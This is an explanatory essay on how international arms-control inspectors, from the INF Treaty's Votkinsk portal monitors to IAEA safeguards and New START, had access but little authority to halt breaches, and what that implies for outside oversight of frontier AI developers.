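# Access without authority: what international inspection regimes suggest for AI oversight

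## What does it mean for inspectors to have access but no authority?

International inspectors use visits and instruments to check whether a country's government is keeping an agreement or obeying a United Nations decision. Most inspections concern weapons, including nuclear material, missiles, chemical arms and tanks. Inspectors usually have access, meaning a right to enter sites, see records, take measurements or question staff. They rarely have a power to halt, meaning a right of their own to stop the activity they are inspecting. The same split now matters for artificial intelligence because, in 2026, some frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have let outsiders look closely at their work without giving them a right to stop it. A few of these outsiders are embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with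 nearly the same access as an employee. If an evaluator finds something worrying, the response depends on escalation, the route by which a concern reaches a manager, a board or a government.

The American inspection of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, was about as clear a case of access without authority as arms control has produced. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out. They were looking for the SS-20, a missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had banned. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a plant in Utah.

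Suppose a truck had come out with an SS-20 on it. The Americans at the gate could have recorded the fact and told Washington, but they had no right to seize the missile or shut the production line. Washington could have raised it in the Special Verification Commission, the two-country forum for such complaints, and the Soviet side could have disagreed. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the accuser in a two-party treaty then has only its own measures left, which may include quitting the treaty.

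### From observation to consequence

Before a breach has consequences, someone has to see it, record it, judge that it is a breach, report it, decide on a response, and act. Inspection regimes differ in how many of these steps inspectors carry out before someone else takes over.

UNIDIR calls seeing and recording monitoring, and machines do much of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Governments also monitor each other from outside with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, supported this monitoring by obliging each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count what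 was inside.

Access has agreed limits too. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment with shrouds or switch off certain computers, so that inspectors can check the claim at issue without learning unrelated secrets. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could X-ray a missile canister to tell which type of missile it held, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal the missile's design.

Judging whether a state has complied is harder than observing what it does. UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analysing information in order to reach a judgement about compliance, and governments rarely admit violations. Dorn and Scott (2000) observe that suspected violators tend to justify themselves. Iraq, their main recent example, offered excuses and claimed to be acting lawfully. They conclude that a respected, impartial body has to establish the breach first, because otherwise the accusation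 comes from an unfriendly country. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018) lists some of the problems such a body faces, including rival readings of the obligation, rival assessments of the evidence, and sometimes no clear mechanism for settling either. The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind over a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The radar was large and easy to see, but the dispute lasted from 1983 to 1993, according to NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), a set of case studies from an American research institute.

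In the big multilateral treaties, officials of the inspecting organisation raise small infringements directly with the government concerned. The head of the organisation may take something more serious to its executive body, a council of member states. In other cases only a member state may complain. It may then be able to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Whether the inspection happens can depend on the voting rule. Under a "red light" rule it goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while under a "green light" rule it goes ahead only if the council approves it.

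If all that fails, the last option is usually to refer the finding to a body that can decide what to do but need not act. That body is often the UN Security Council, and UNIDIR says that sending it a case is "no guarantee of action". The Council's decisions bind every UN member and can include sanctions or force, but according to the handbook, governments ignore many of its resolutions and economic sanctions usually take too long to work. In 1993 the United States brought the Council satellite evidence against North Korea, but the Council ultimately did nothing about the breach.

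An enforcement trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that ties a finding or complaint to a consequence. It is meant to shorten the path from one to the other. The best-known example is snapback, in which lifted sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so inaction brings the penalty instead of preventing it.

Every step between detection and response takes time, so arms controllers care about timely warning, which means detecting a violation early enough for others to respond before the violator gains what it wants. *AI Verification*, a report on arms control for military AI, quotes a version of the test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense: detecting a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". An inspector who can only report needs enough warning for a council to meet, argue and vote, and then for sanctions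 to take effect, while one who can shut something down on the spot needs very little.

The word "veto" can be confusing here because it has several meanings. People sometimes use it for an inspector's power to halt an activity. The Security Council veto tends to have the opposite effect, because each of the five permanent members can block a decision, including one to punish a violator. UNIDIR's handbook also uses the word for a country's right under some treaties to reject particular people or nationalities from the list of inspectors.

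### Four classes of regime

Sorted by where the inspectors' part ends, and by what waits on the other side, regimes fall into four rough classes.

| Class | What inspectors may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch, without ruling on compliance | Foreign observers at large European military exercises under the 1986 Stockholm Document |
| Report and refer | Make findings for a body that may or may not act | IAEA safeguards, where the agency's Board of Governors can report a country to the Security Council |
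| Fixed trigger | Make findings under a rule that already sets a consequence | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, with its snapback of sanctions |
| Direct power to halt or destroy | Stop an activity, or have banned items destroyed | The UN Special Commission in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Under the Iran deal, a complaint by a participating government started the snapback of sanctions, so the inspectors could not start it themselves. The American inspectors at Votkinsk belong in the "report and refer" category, although they reported to their own government. They were carrying out a party-on-party inspection, in which the states in an agreement inspect each other without an international body.

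Most major arms treaties have weak enforcement provisions or none. UNIDIR's handbook includes a table of the enforcement provisions in major multilateral arms treaties from 1925 to 1997. Of its fourteen entries, five have no enforcement provision and three have only referral to the Security Council. The strongest entries, for nuclear and chemical weapons and for nuclear testing, add measures such as suspending a member's rights or cutting off technical assistance. No entry gives an inspector the right to stop anything. The handbook's glossary defines enforcement more strictly, as the power to coerce a state into compliance, and reserves it to the Security Council. By that definition, most of the measures in the table would be milder than enforcement.

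### How common is each kind of oversight?

Fourteen entries are a small sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a much larger one, a database of arms control agreements since 1817 built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. They released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later. One of its four datasets covers verified compliance mechanisms, the individual arrangements a treaty sets up for checking compliance. In April 2026 the centre invited teams to look for lessons about AI in the data.

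Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by level of oversight. At the top is verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what governments say. Next comes demonstrated compliance, where governments report on themselves and nobody checks. Below that is consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism exists. The last level is no oversight of any kind, and it is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements. (A heading in the piece turns this into 40% of all regulated weapons, which is a different and much bolder claim. The count is of agreements.)

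The highest of the four levels Wan and colleagues describe is a right of access. The levels measure checking, and a treaty can have plenty of checking and no enforcement. An agreement whose inspectors can only write to a council therefore ranks at the same level as one with automatic penalties, although Wan and colleagues do say that agreements "without enforcement mechanisms" have nothing to slow their collapse.

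Even independent verification, the highest level of oversight, has become rare in new agreements. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with it in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Who inspects depends mostly on how many countries sign. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines the 99 verification mechanisms in the database. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties verify each other's compliance. That share falls to 53% in multilateral agreements, where a body created by the treaty does the work in 26% of cases and an existing outside body in 21%. This makes practical sense because two countries can manage a pair of inspection teams. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate,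 and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

International inspectors also do a different job from states that inspect each other. By Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count, international bodies use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate that states do. Chennery and colleagues find that international inspectors get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items.

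International bodies account for only 21% of all mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that deal with accusations, called challenges. About two in five of their mechanisms involve a challenge, compared with about one in twenty of the party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. That seems plausible, but a large caveat is that the 13 are treaty provisions, which show only whom governments chose to carry out a challenge inspection if one were ever requested. UNIDIR's handbook describes actual challenge inspections as infrequent and a last resort.

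### A score for verification

Counting mechanisms treats a glance through a fence and a month inside a laboratory as equals. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to do better with a composite verification intensity score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers 31 agreements. It combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
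- whether an inspection starts automatically or the host can delay or refuse it (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement has provisions on national technical means

The last two count for less because the team regards them as institutional architecture that does not directly verify anything. The team acknowledges that these weights are a choice, and its online tool lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. The published scores below use the default settings.

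| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons have stricter checks on average, scoring 13.97 points higher, but there are clear exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, yet it scores close to the bottom because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Open Skies, which lets countries fly observation aircraft over each other, scores above the average for high-risk treaties. The team attributes this pattern to politics. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand tough inspection of the other, so their treaties take the top three places.

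START I's lead may also come partly from the scoring. The number of mechanisms carries one of the two heaviest weights, and START I had many, including conversion inspections, close-out inspections, exhibitions of weapons, and round-the-clock monitoring. The same weighting would give a low score to a short agreement with one very powerful inspector.

In the score, "trigger" refers to what starts an inspection. None of the six variables covers what follows a bad result, so the Iran deal's score of 48.82 does not reflect snapback, the feature that most distinguishes it from the treaties above it.

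The other analyses have the same gap. They describe who inspects, for what purpose and how much access they are allowed. None reports a variable for an inspector's right to stop an activity, and the published results don't show whether the database records such a right. So these figures are not evidence that powers to halt are rare, or that regimes without such powers fail.

These results also warrant caution because the work was done quickly. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* describes a two-day online sprint with more than 20 teams. Two of the teams give different numbers for the treaties that the 99 mechanisms come from. Chennery and colleagues count 31, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that every clause in the dataset protecting national technical means from interference is bilateral. But according to UNIDIR's handbook, the standard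 clause appears in the 1990 treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed. Either the coding missed it or the category is narrower than it sounds. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference also lists another team with its own verification index from the same database, so the ranking above is one of several possible.

The bigger limit is that all these numbers measure the design of agreements. A challenge provision counts the same whether states use it every year or never. The INF Treaty keeps its score of 53.74 although it collapsed in 2019, and the Iran deal keeps its score although the United States withdrew. Case histories are needed to find out what inspection achieved. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, listing each agreement's core powers beside the known instances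 of non-compliance.

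## How can inspection restrain anyone if inspectors cannot stop anything?

Inspectors who cannot stop a breach can still inform other governments about it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that when monitoring is weak, governments have less to fear from cheating, more reason to cheat first in case the other side already is, and little chance of being stopped in time. Good monitoring should therefore deter cheating, because detection makes a response more likely. It should also reassure rivals, because a government that complies can prove it, and they then need not race. Finally, it should give other governments timely warning, so that they can protect themselves even if nobody punishes the cheat.

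### When cheating does not pay

Deterrence is the easiest of these to pin down with algebra. Suppose a government gets 0 if it keeps an agreement. If it cheats and goes unpunished, it gains g. If it cheats and others punish it, it loses L. Inspectors detect a breach with probability p, and once they have, other governments respond with probability r. Punishment then follows a breach with probability p·r, and the expected value of cheating is

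(1 − p·r)·g − p·r·L

Complying is the better choice when that number is below zero, which rearranges to

p·r > g / (g + L)

Suppose a cheater gains 10 if it goes unpunished and loses 30 if it is punished. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of punishment is below 10/40, or 0.25. If an excellent inspectorate catches 90% of breaches but the governments it reports to act on only 20% of those, the chance of punishment is 0.18, and cheating still gains 2.8 on average. If a mediocre inspectorate catches only 50% but its governments act on 60% of those, the chance is 0.30. Cheating then loses 2 on average, so the mediocre inspectorate deters it even though the excellent one does not.

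Since p cannot exceed 1, p·r cannot exceed r. If governments act on one report in five, even perfect detection raises p·r only to 0.20, and adding cameras cannot raise it further. The basic weakness of access without authority is that inspectors mostly control p, while others control r and L.

A power to halt breaches can prevent harm directly, but it would deter little without a penalty. It would make some response nearly certain. However, if a government caught cheating only has to start complying again, L is zero and the threshold rises to 1. Unless the attempt itself takes substantial resources, the government may as well try.

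Inspectors have some influence on g. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, Lippitz and Strait (1989) studied the short-notice inspections that the United States wanted in START. They expected the Soviet Union to do everything it could to keep these visits from finding anything, but argued that the visits might still deter cheating because hiding from them costs money. A government that has to scatter its missile production over many small sites gets fewer missiles for its budget. In the example above, with p·r fixed at 0.18, cheating is no longer worthwhile once g falls below about 6.6.

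The same analysis shows how an inspection can backfire. Suppose a satellite photographs a banned missile and the host moves it before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors find nothing, and an accusation is then harder to sustain than it would have been with the satellite picture alone.

Lippitz and Strait also allow for false accusations. They set the value of undetected cheating at 1 and of a false accusation at 0, and their condition for compliance is

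x·(1 − V2) + y·V3 > 1

Here x is the chance that cheating draws a response, y is the chance that an honest party avoids one, V2 is the value of cheating and getting caught, and V3 is the value of complying in peace. When y is 1, this reduces to the simpler condition, with x replacing p·r. A council that punishes too readily can undo deterrence, just as one that is too reluctant to punish can. If others wrongly punish an honest government 10% of the time, and being punished is worth −30 to it, honesty is worth −3. The threshold in the example then rises from 0.25 to 0.325, and the mediocre inspectorate no longer deters cheating.

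The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives two planning values for the chance that its nuclear accounting would detect a diversion, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". At 20%, even a guaranteed response deters diversion only if the loss from being caught is more than four times the gain from going undetected. The agency usually holds the false-alarm rate in its statistical tests to 5% or less, although an alarm leads to an investigation rather than a punishment.

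Nobody can use this model to calculate deterrence for a real country. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The relevant probabilities are the potential cheat's own estimates, and they are not independent. Vivid evidence raises r, while a heavier penalty may lower it because punishing usually hurts the punisher too. The model also treats a government as one person making one choice, and it sets the value of compliance at 0 for everyone, although many governments would keep an agreement they like without inspectors.

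### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worried mainly about r and L. He set out the problem in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), and a much-quoted *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961). The debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought the debaters were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. A government that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the reaction will not fear detection, however likely it is.

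*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé expected a weak reaction to a breach. Public attention around the world fades quickly. Sanctions are hard to sustain because the injured country often does not want to jeopardise its other policies over a breach that has already succeeded. They also work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. International organisations might help keep up the pressure, but a violator can also exploit their weaknesses.

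That leaves military measures, which Iklé divided into restorative and punitive. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. L is again zero in the algebra, and Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than before, perhaps through a large military build-up. Iklé thought this would deter better, but it demands what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must pay more for defence and accept a more dangerous competition.

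Later American experience gives his pessimism some support. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a persistent critic of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, a treaty's supporters can lower r.

Roberts's review of the next forty years gives a more mixed picture. By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many governments were complying with them, and the machinery for handling disputes and sanctions had grown far beyond what Iklé had foreseen. But Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime. Multilateral treaties had also created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only some of the members. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach, as did East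 Asian states in Iraq's. Sometimes no restorative measure is available either. When Russia kept its biological arsenal, for example, the United States was not going to rebuild the one it had given up in 1969.

One objection to Iklé is that punishment is not the only useful response. When Russia breached the INF Treaty, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended better tracking and interception of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, to cancel any advantage Russia hoped to gain. Iklé would have answered that this only removes the advantage without punishing the breach. But a defence that stays in place also reduces the gain from the next violation, whether or not anyone detects it.

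Inspectors can also raise r by supplying impartial findings, which Dorn and Scott called for, as did Iklé. Roberts describes how the United States, lacking such a finding, failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many of those allies distrusted American evidence afterwards, though Roberts adds that arguing about evidence is also more convenient than acting on it.

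### Proving a negative

Iklé wrote that detection was "not enough", which is weaker than calling it useless. Reassurance, in particular, does not depend on r.

Suppose a rival initially sees a 30% chance that a government is cheating, and inspectors then find nothing. If the inspectors would have caught a breach 90% of the time and never raise false alarms, the rival's estimate should fall to about 4%. If they would have caught it only half the time, it should fall to about 18%. The excellent inspectorate in the earlier example therefore reassures rivals far more than the mediocre one, even though only the mediocre one deterred cheating. An honest government that wants others to know it is honest may need only inspectors without authority. But the rival's initial estimate depends partly on deterrence, and 30% may be too low if everyone knows that cheating goes unpunished.

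Reassurance also fails when nobody trusts the search. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. But Iraq had been good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them, and they kept believing the programmes existed. According to Baker's review of nuclear verification, an earlier IAEA system concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest widely adopted systems have no known major failures, which is encouraging, although an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

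How much doubt to tolerate is partly a political choice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Opponents of an agreement can always describe one more way to evade it, so better instruments may not settle the argument.

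### Time to respond

Even a willing government needs time. As an inequality, the test for timely warning is

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The IAEA sets numerical goals for detection. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. The goals below are the defaults from its 2001 glossary. The agency may allow itself longer in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

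| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

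In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could in theory finish the weapon components before the next inspection, and before other governments had begun to decide how to respond.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls the one-month goal "puzzling" for this reason. He accepts the estimate of seven to ten days for conversion, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thinks a month is far too short for diplomacy. Even getting the matter from the inspectors to the IAEA's board and then to the Security Council would take longer than the conversion. He would also cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which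 would make the problem worse.

The agency has also fallen short of its goals in practice. Heinonen (2017), writing for the American think tank FDD, reports that in 2000 it fully met its timeliness goals for bomb-usable material at 85% of facilities and partly met them at another 7%.

There are two replies to Cochran. First, the conversion times assume the worst case, in which a state already has every secret workshop it needs and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Few states would be so well prepared, and a state could be caught while preparing. Second, late detection can still deter, because a state may be punished after the harm is done. This works for some breaches but less well for a nuclear weapon, because a state that has one is much harder to punish, so r may collapse at the moment the breach succeeds.

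Some weapons leave rivals plenty of time to respond. A battleship in the 1920s took years to build, so a rival that noticed one under construction could start building its own. At the other extreme, Daley warns that discovering a forbidden AI training run after someone has copied the finished model comes too late to serve as a warning.

### When access is too dangerous to grant

All this assumes that the host lets inspectors in. That seldom happens, even though arming is expensive and both sides could often do better by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that one reason is that the access inspectors need can also help an enemy plan an attack. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government can always prove its compliance by granting enough access.

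Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Detection ends the deal, and with it a reward worth up to S. The first state therefore keeps the deal only if

δ·[λ + τ·(1 − λ)]·S ≥ δ·λ·G − k

where G is how much better off it would be armed than punished, and δ discounts the next period's payoffs. The left side is what it expects to lose by trying to arm, and the right side is what it expects to gain, less the cost. This is a close relative of the earlier deterrence condition, and it sets a minimum for τ.

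There is also a maximum level of openness, because the more the watching state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Past some point it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal, and the host, foreseeing this, refuses to open up that far. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. The minimum is higher for weapons that are small, quick to make or easily mistaken for civilian goods. Unrelated secrets in the same buildings lower the maximum, and AI companies' trade secrets could do the same.

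The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this well. The great powers were able to limit large warships without inspections because spies and reporters could see the shipyards. They never managed to limit armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspection, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French learned of the shortage, Britain's promise to defend them against Germany would be worth much less.

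Coe and Vaynman reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Iklé. They show that if monitoring gave away no military advantage, some level of it would always support a deal, even if the watching state could respond only slowly and badly. With perfect monitoring, that state would be no worse off than with no deal. But in their model detected cheating always ends the deal, which leaves out Iklé's reluctant government that sees the breach and carries on as before. This omission is serious for inspectors who report to a divided council.

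Other critics doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) blames conflicting aims, since the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that governments negotiate limits to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and that with enough monitoring a rival's intentions stop mattering. Their argument is persuasive only if somebody reliably acts on what the monitors find.

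Their evidence is good on particular negotiations but thinner on the general claim. They say the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Baker's history also suggests that governments can sometimes live with exposure. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

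Coe and Vaynman suggest easing the trade-off by using an outside inspector who tells the rival only whether the host is complying. In principle, this reassures the rival without revealing the host's secrets to it. But both sides have to trust the inspector, and Iraq had reason not to, because the CIA had infiltrated the UN inspection teams there.

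## What did American and Soviet inspectors achieve by watching each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own inspectors, so they did not have to find one they both trusted. Under the INF Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch. The inspectors had no power to stop a breach, but within three years both governments had destroyed every missile they had declared.

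### From the first count to the last missile

In July and August 1988, American teams began by visiting all 133 Soviet sites on the treaty's list, where they counted what was there and compared it with the Soviet declarations. Soviet teams did the same at American sites. Roland Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, recalled in *The INF Treaty* that Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying the missile became unstable outside it. They eventually relented, and the Americans weighed and measured both its stages with their own equipment.

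From these baseline counts, each side knew how much the other had to destroy. The Soviets blew up their SS-20s. The Americans bolted their Pershing rocket motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings, and they sawed their cruise missiles in half. Inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, allowed them to point out any departure from the agreed procedure to the escort officer. They could also withhold their signatures from the elimination report, which Lajoie's teams signed only when they were satisfied.

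After a base's missiles were removed, inspectors made a close-out visit to confirm that it could no longer support them. They could also return later. Lajoie mentions a base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium, and his inspectors would still have had the right to visit it.

The return visits were short-notice inspections. A team landed at an agreed airport and named a site, and the host had nine hours to get the team there. According to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Each side used all 60 of its visits in the first three years.

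The protocol let inspectors stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile from leaving a site during a search until they had looked at it. But a search lasted at most 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed, and the protocol gave them no right to keep a missile they found. They also had to avoid interfering with the site's work. Lajoie described his job as recording findings and sending them to Washington, where other people judged compliance.

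The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives these totals:

| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | 31 | 133 |
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| All banned items destroyed | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Inspections carried out over 13 years | 851 | 540 |

### The railcars at Votkinsk

The resident inspectors at Votkinsk had a harder problem than the teams watching missiles being destroyed, because the plant was still allowed to make missiles. It assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile whose canister and first stage looked much like those of the banned SS-20. One reliable difference was that the SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but nobody could see that from outside the canister. The Americans worried that the Soviets might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

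The Americans living at the gate could patrol the fence and weigh and measure anything big enough to hold an SS-20. They could not enter the plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the official history. Keeping them outside was one way to ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the Americans could check what came out without studying how the Soviets built it. The Soviet post was in Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made Pershing rocket motors.

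Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a canister opened and look inside. If the plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and the inspectors picked eight at random, they would have had a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20 and about a 67% chance of finding at least one of ten. Those odds might deter a secret production run, but the inspectors would probably miss a single smuggled missile. The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every missile that left the plant, using a railcar-sized machine called CargoScan.

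CargoScan ran late, and the treaty's opponents in Washington used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify compliance. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready. The Soviets disagreed, objecting to its safety procedures and to the storage of its images on magnetic tape. Twenty-five years later, Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* in The Moscow Times that the Soviets had also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and reveal about its design.

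On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The American commander asked for a scan and the Soviets refused. By agreement, both sides moved the car into a building in the American compound and watched over it for more than a week while their governments talked. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards putting their weapons on the floor so that everyone could throw a Nerf football around. The Soviets told the Americans that the factory's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

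On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the car was leaving. The American commander declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs, and used his right to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be a legal SS-25. It left without being X-rayed. Two more railcars left the same day, and the Americans inspected them by hand but could not X-ray them either.

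Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days working out changes that met the Soviet objections without weakening the scan. The machine was imaging missiles by the end of March.

The inspectors at Votkinsk saw the problem at once, used the next-best check available and reported the matter to their superiors within hours. But they could not keep the railcars there, and the first one stayed only as long as the Soviets agreed to leave it. Even with a right to block the exit, it is hard to see how thirty American inspectors could have enforced it against the soldiers with Kalashnikovs who accompanied the missiles.

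They did not really need one, because the stakes at the gate were low. Even if both other canisters had held an SS-20, two missiles would have made little difference when the Soviet Union was destroying 654 of them. The Americans had plenty of time to complain, and both governments wanted the treaty to survive. The settlement is good evidence that access can work when a breach is small and both sides want to fix it, but much weaker evidence about a breach that one side badly wants to get away with.

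Lifflander says American officials declared the episode an "ambiguity" at the time, but a presidential report in 1993 listed it as a violation. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reprints the list of six violations. Most of the others were also procedural, such as moving missiles on their launchers when the treaty did not allow it. The Soviets changed that practice after the Special Verification Commission discussed it. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate's Democratic majority, judges that none of the six mattered militarily.

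### What inspectors had no right to look for

A seventh case, which the 1993 report called a probable violation, was more embarrassing. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a type of missile that the Soviet Union was supposed to have eliminated by the previous November. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had them, and the three countries held 72 in total. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, to countries that had never signed it.

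By then, American inspectors had carried out hundreds of inspections without learning of these missiles. They could visit only the sites on the treaty's list, and Lajoie had warned that the treaty was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime. American satellites and spies had also missed the missiles. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. Broader access would have helped the inspectors only if someone had known which country to send them to.

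### New START's paper trail

New START, signed in 2010, applied the same idea to long-range nuclear weapons, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch until no missiles covered by it remained, but New START left most of the weapons in service, so its inspectors had to check a large, moving inventory with a few visits a year.

The two governments exchanged data on their forces, including where the weapons were, and every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier. When a weapon moved or changed status, its owner had to notify the other side. An inspector could then visit a base and check whether the weapons there matched the declarations. To hide an extra missile, a government would have had to keep it out of the records, away from any base that inspectors might choose, and out of sight of satellites.

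Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the State Department. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I had allowed 28 short-notice visits, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each New START visit covered more, sometimes as much as two of the older kind. Any dispute went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed how the treaty was working. The commission could not penalize either side.

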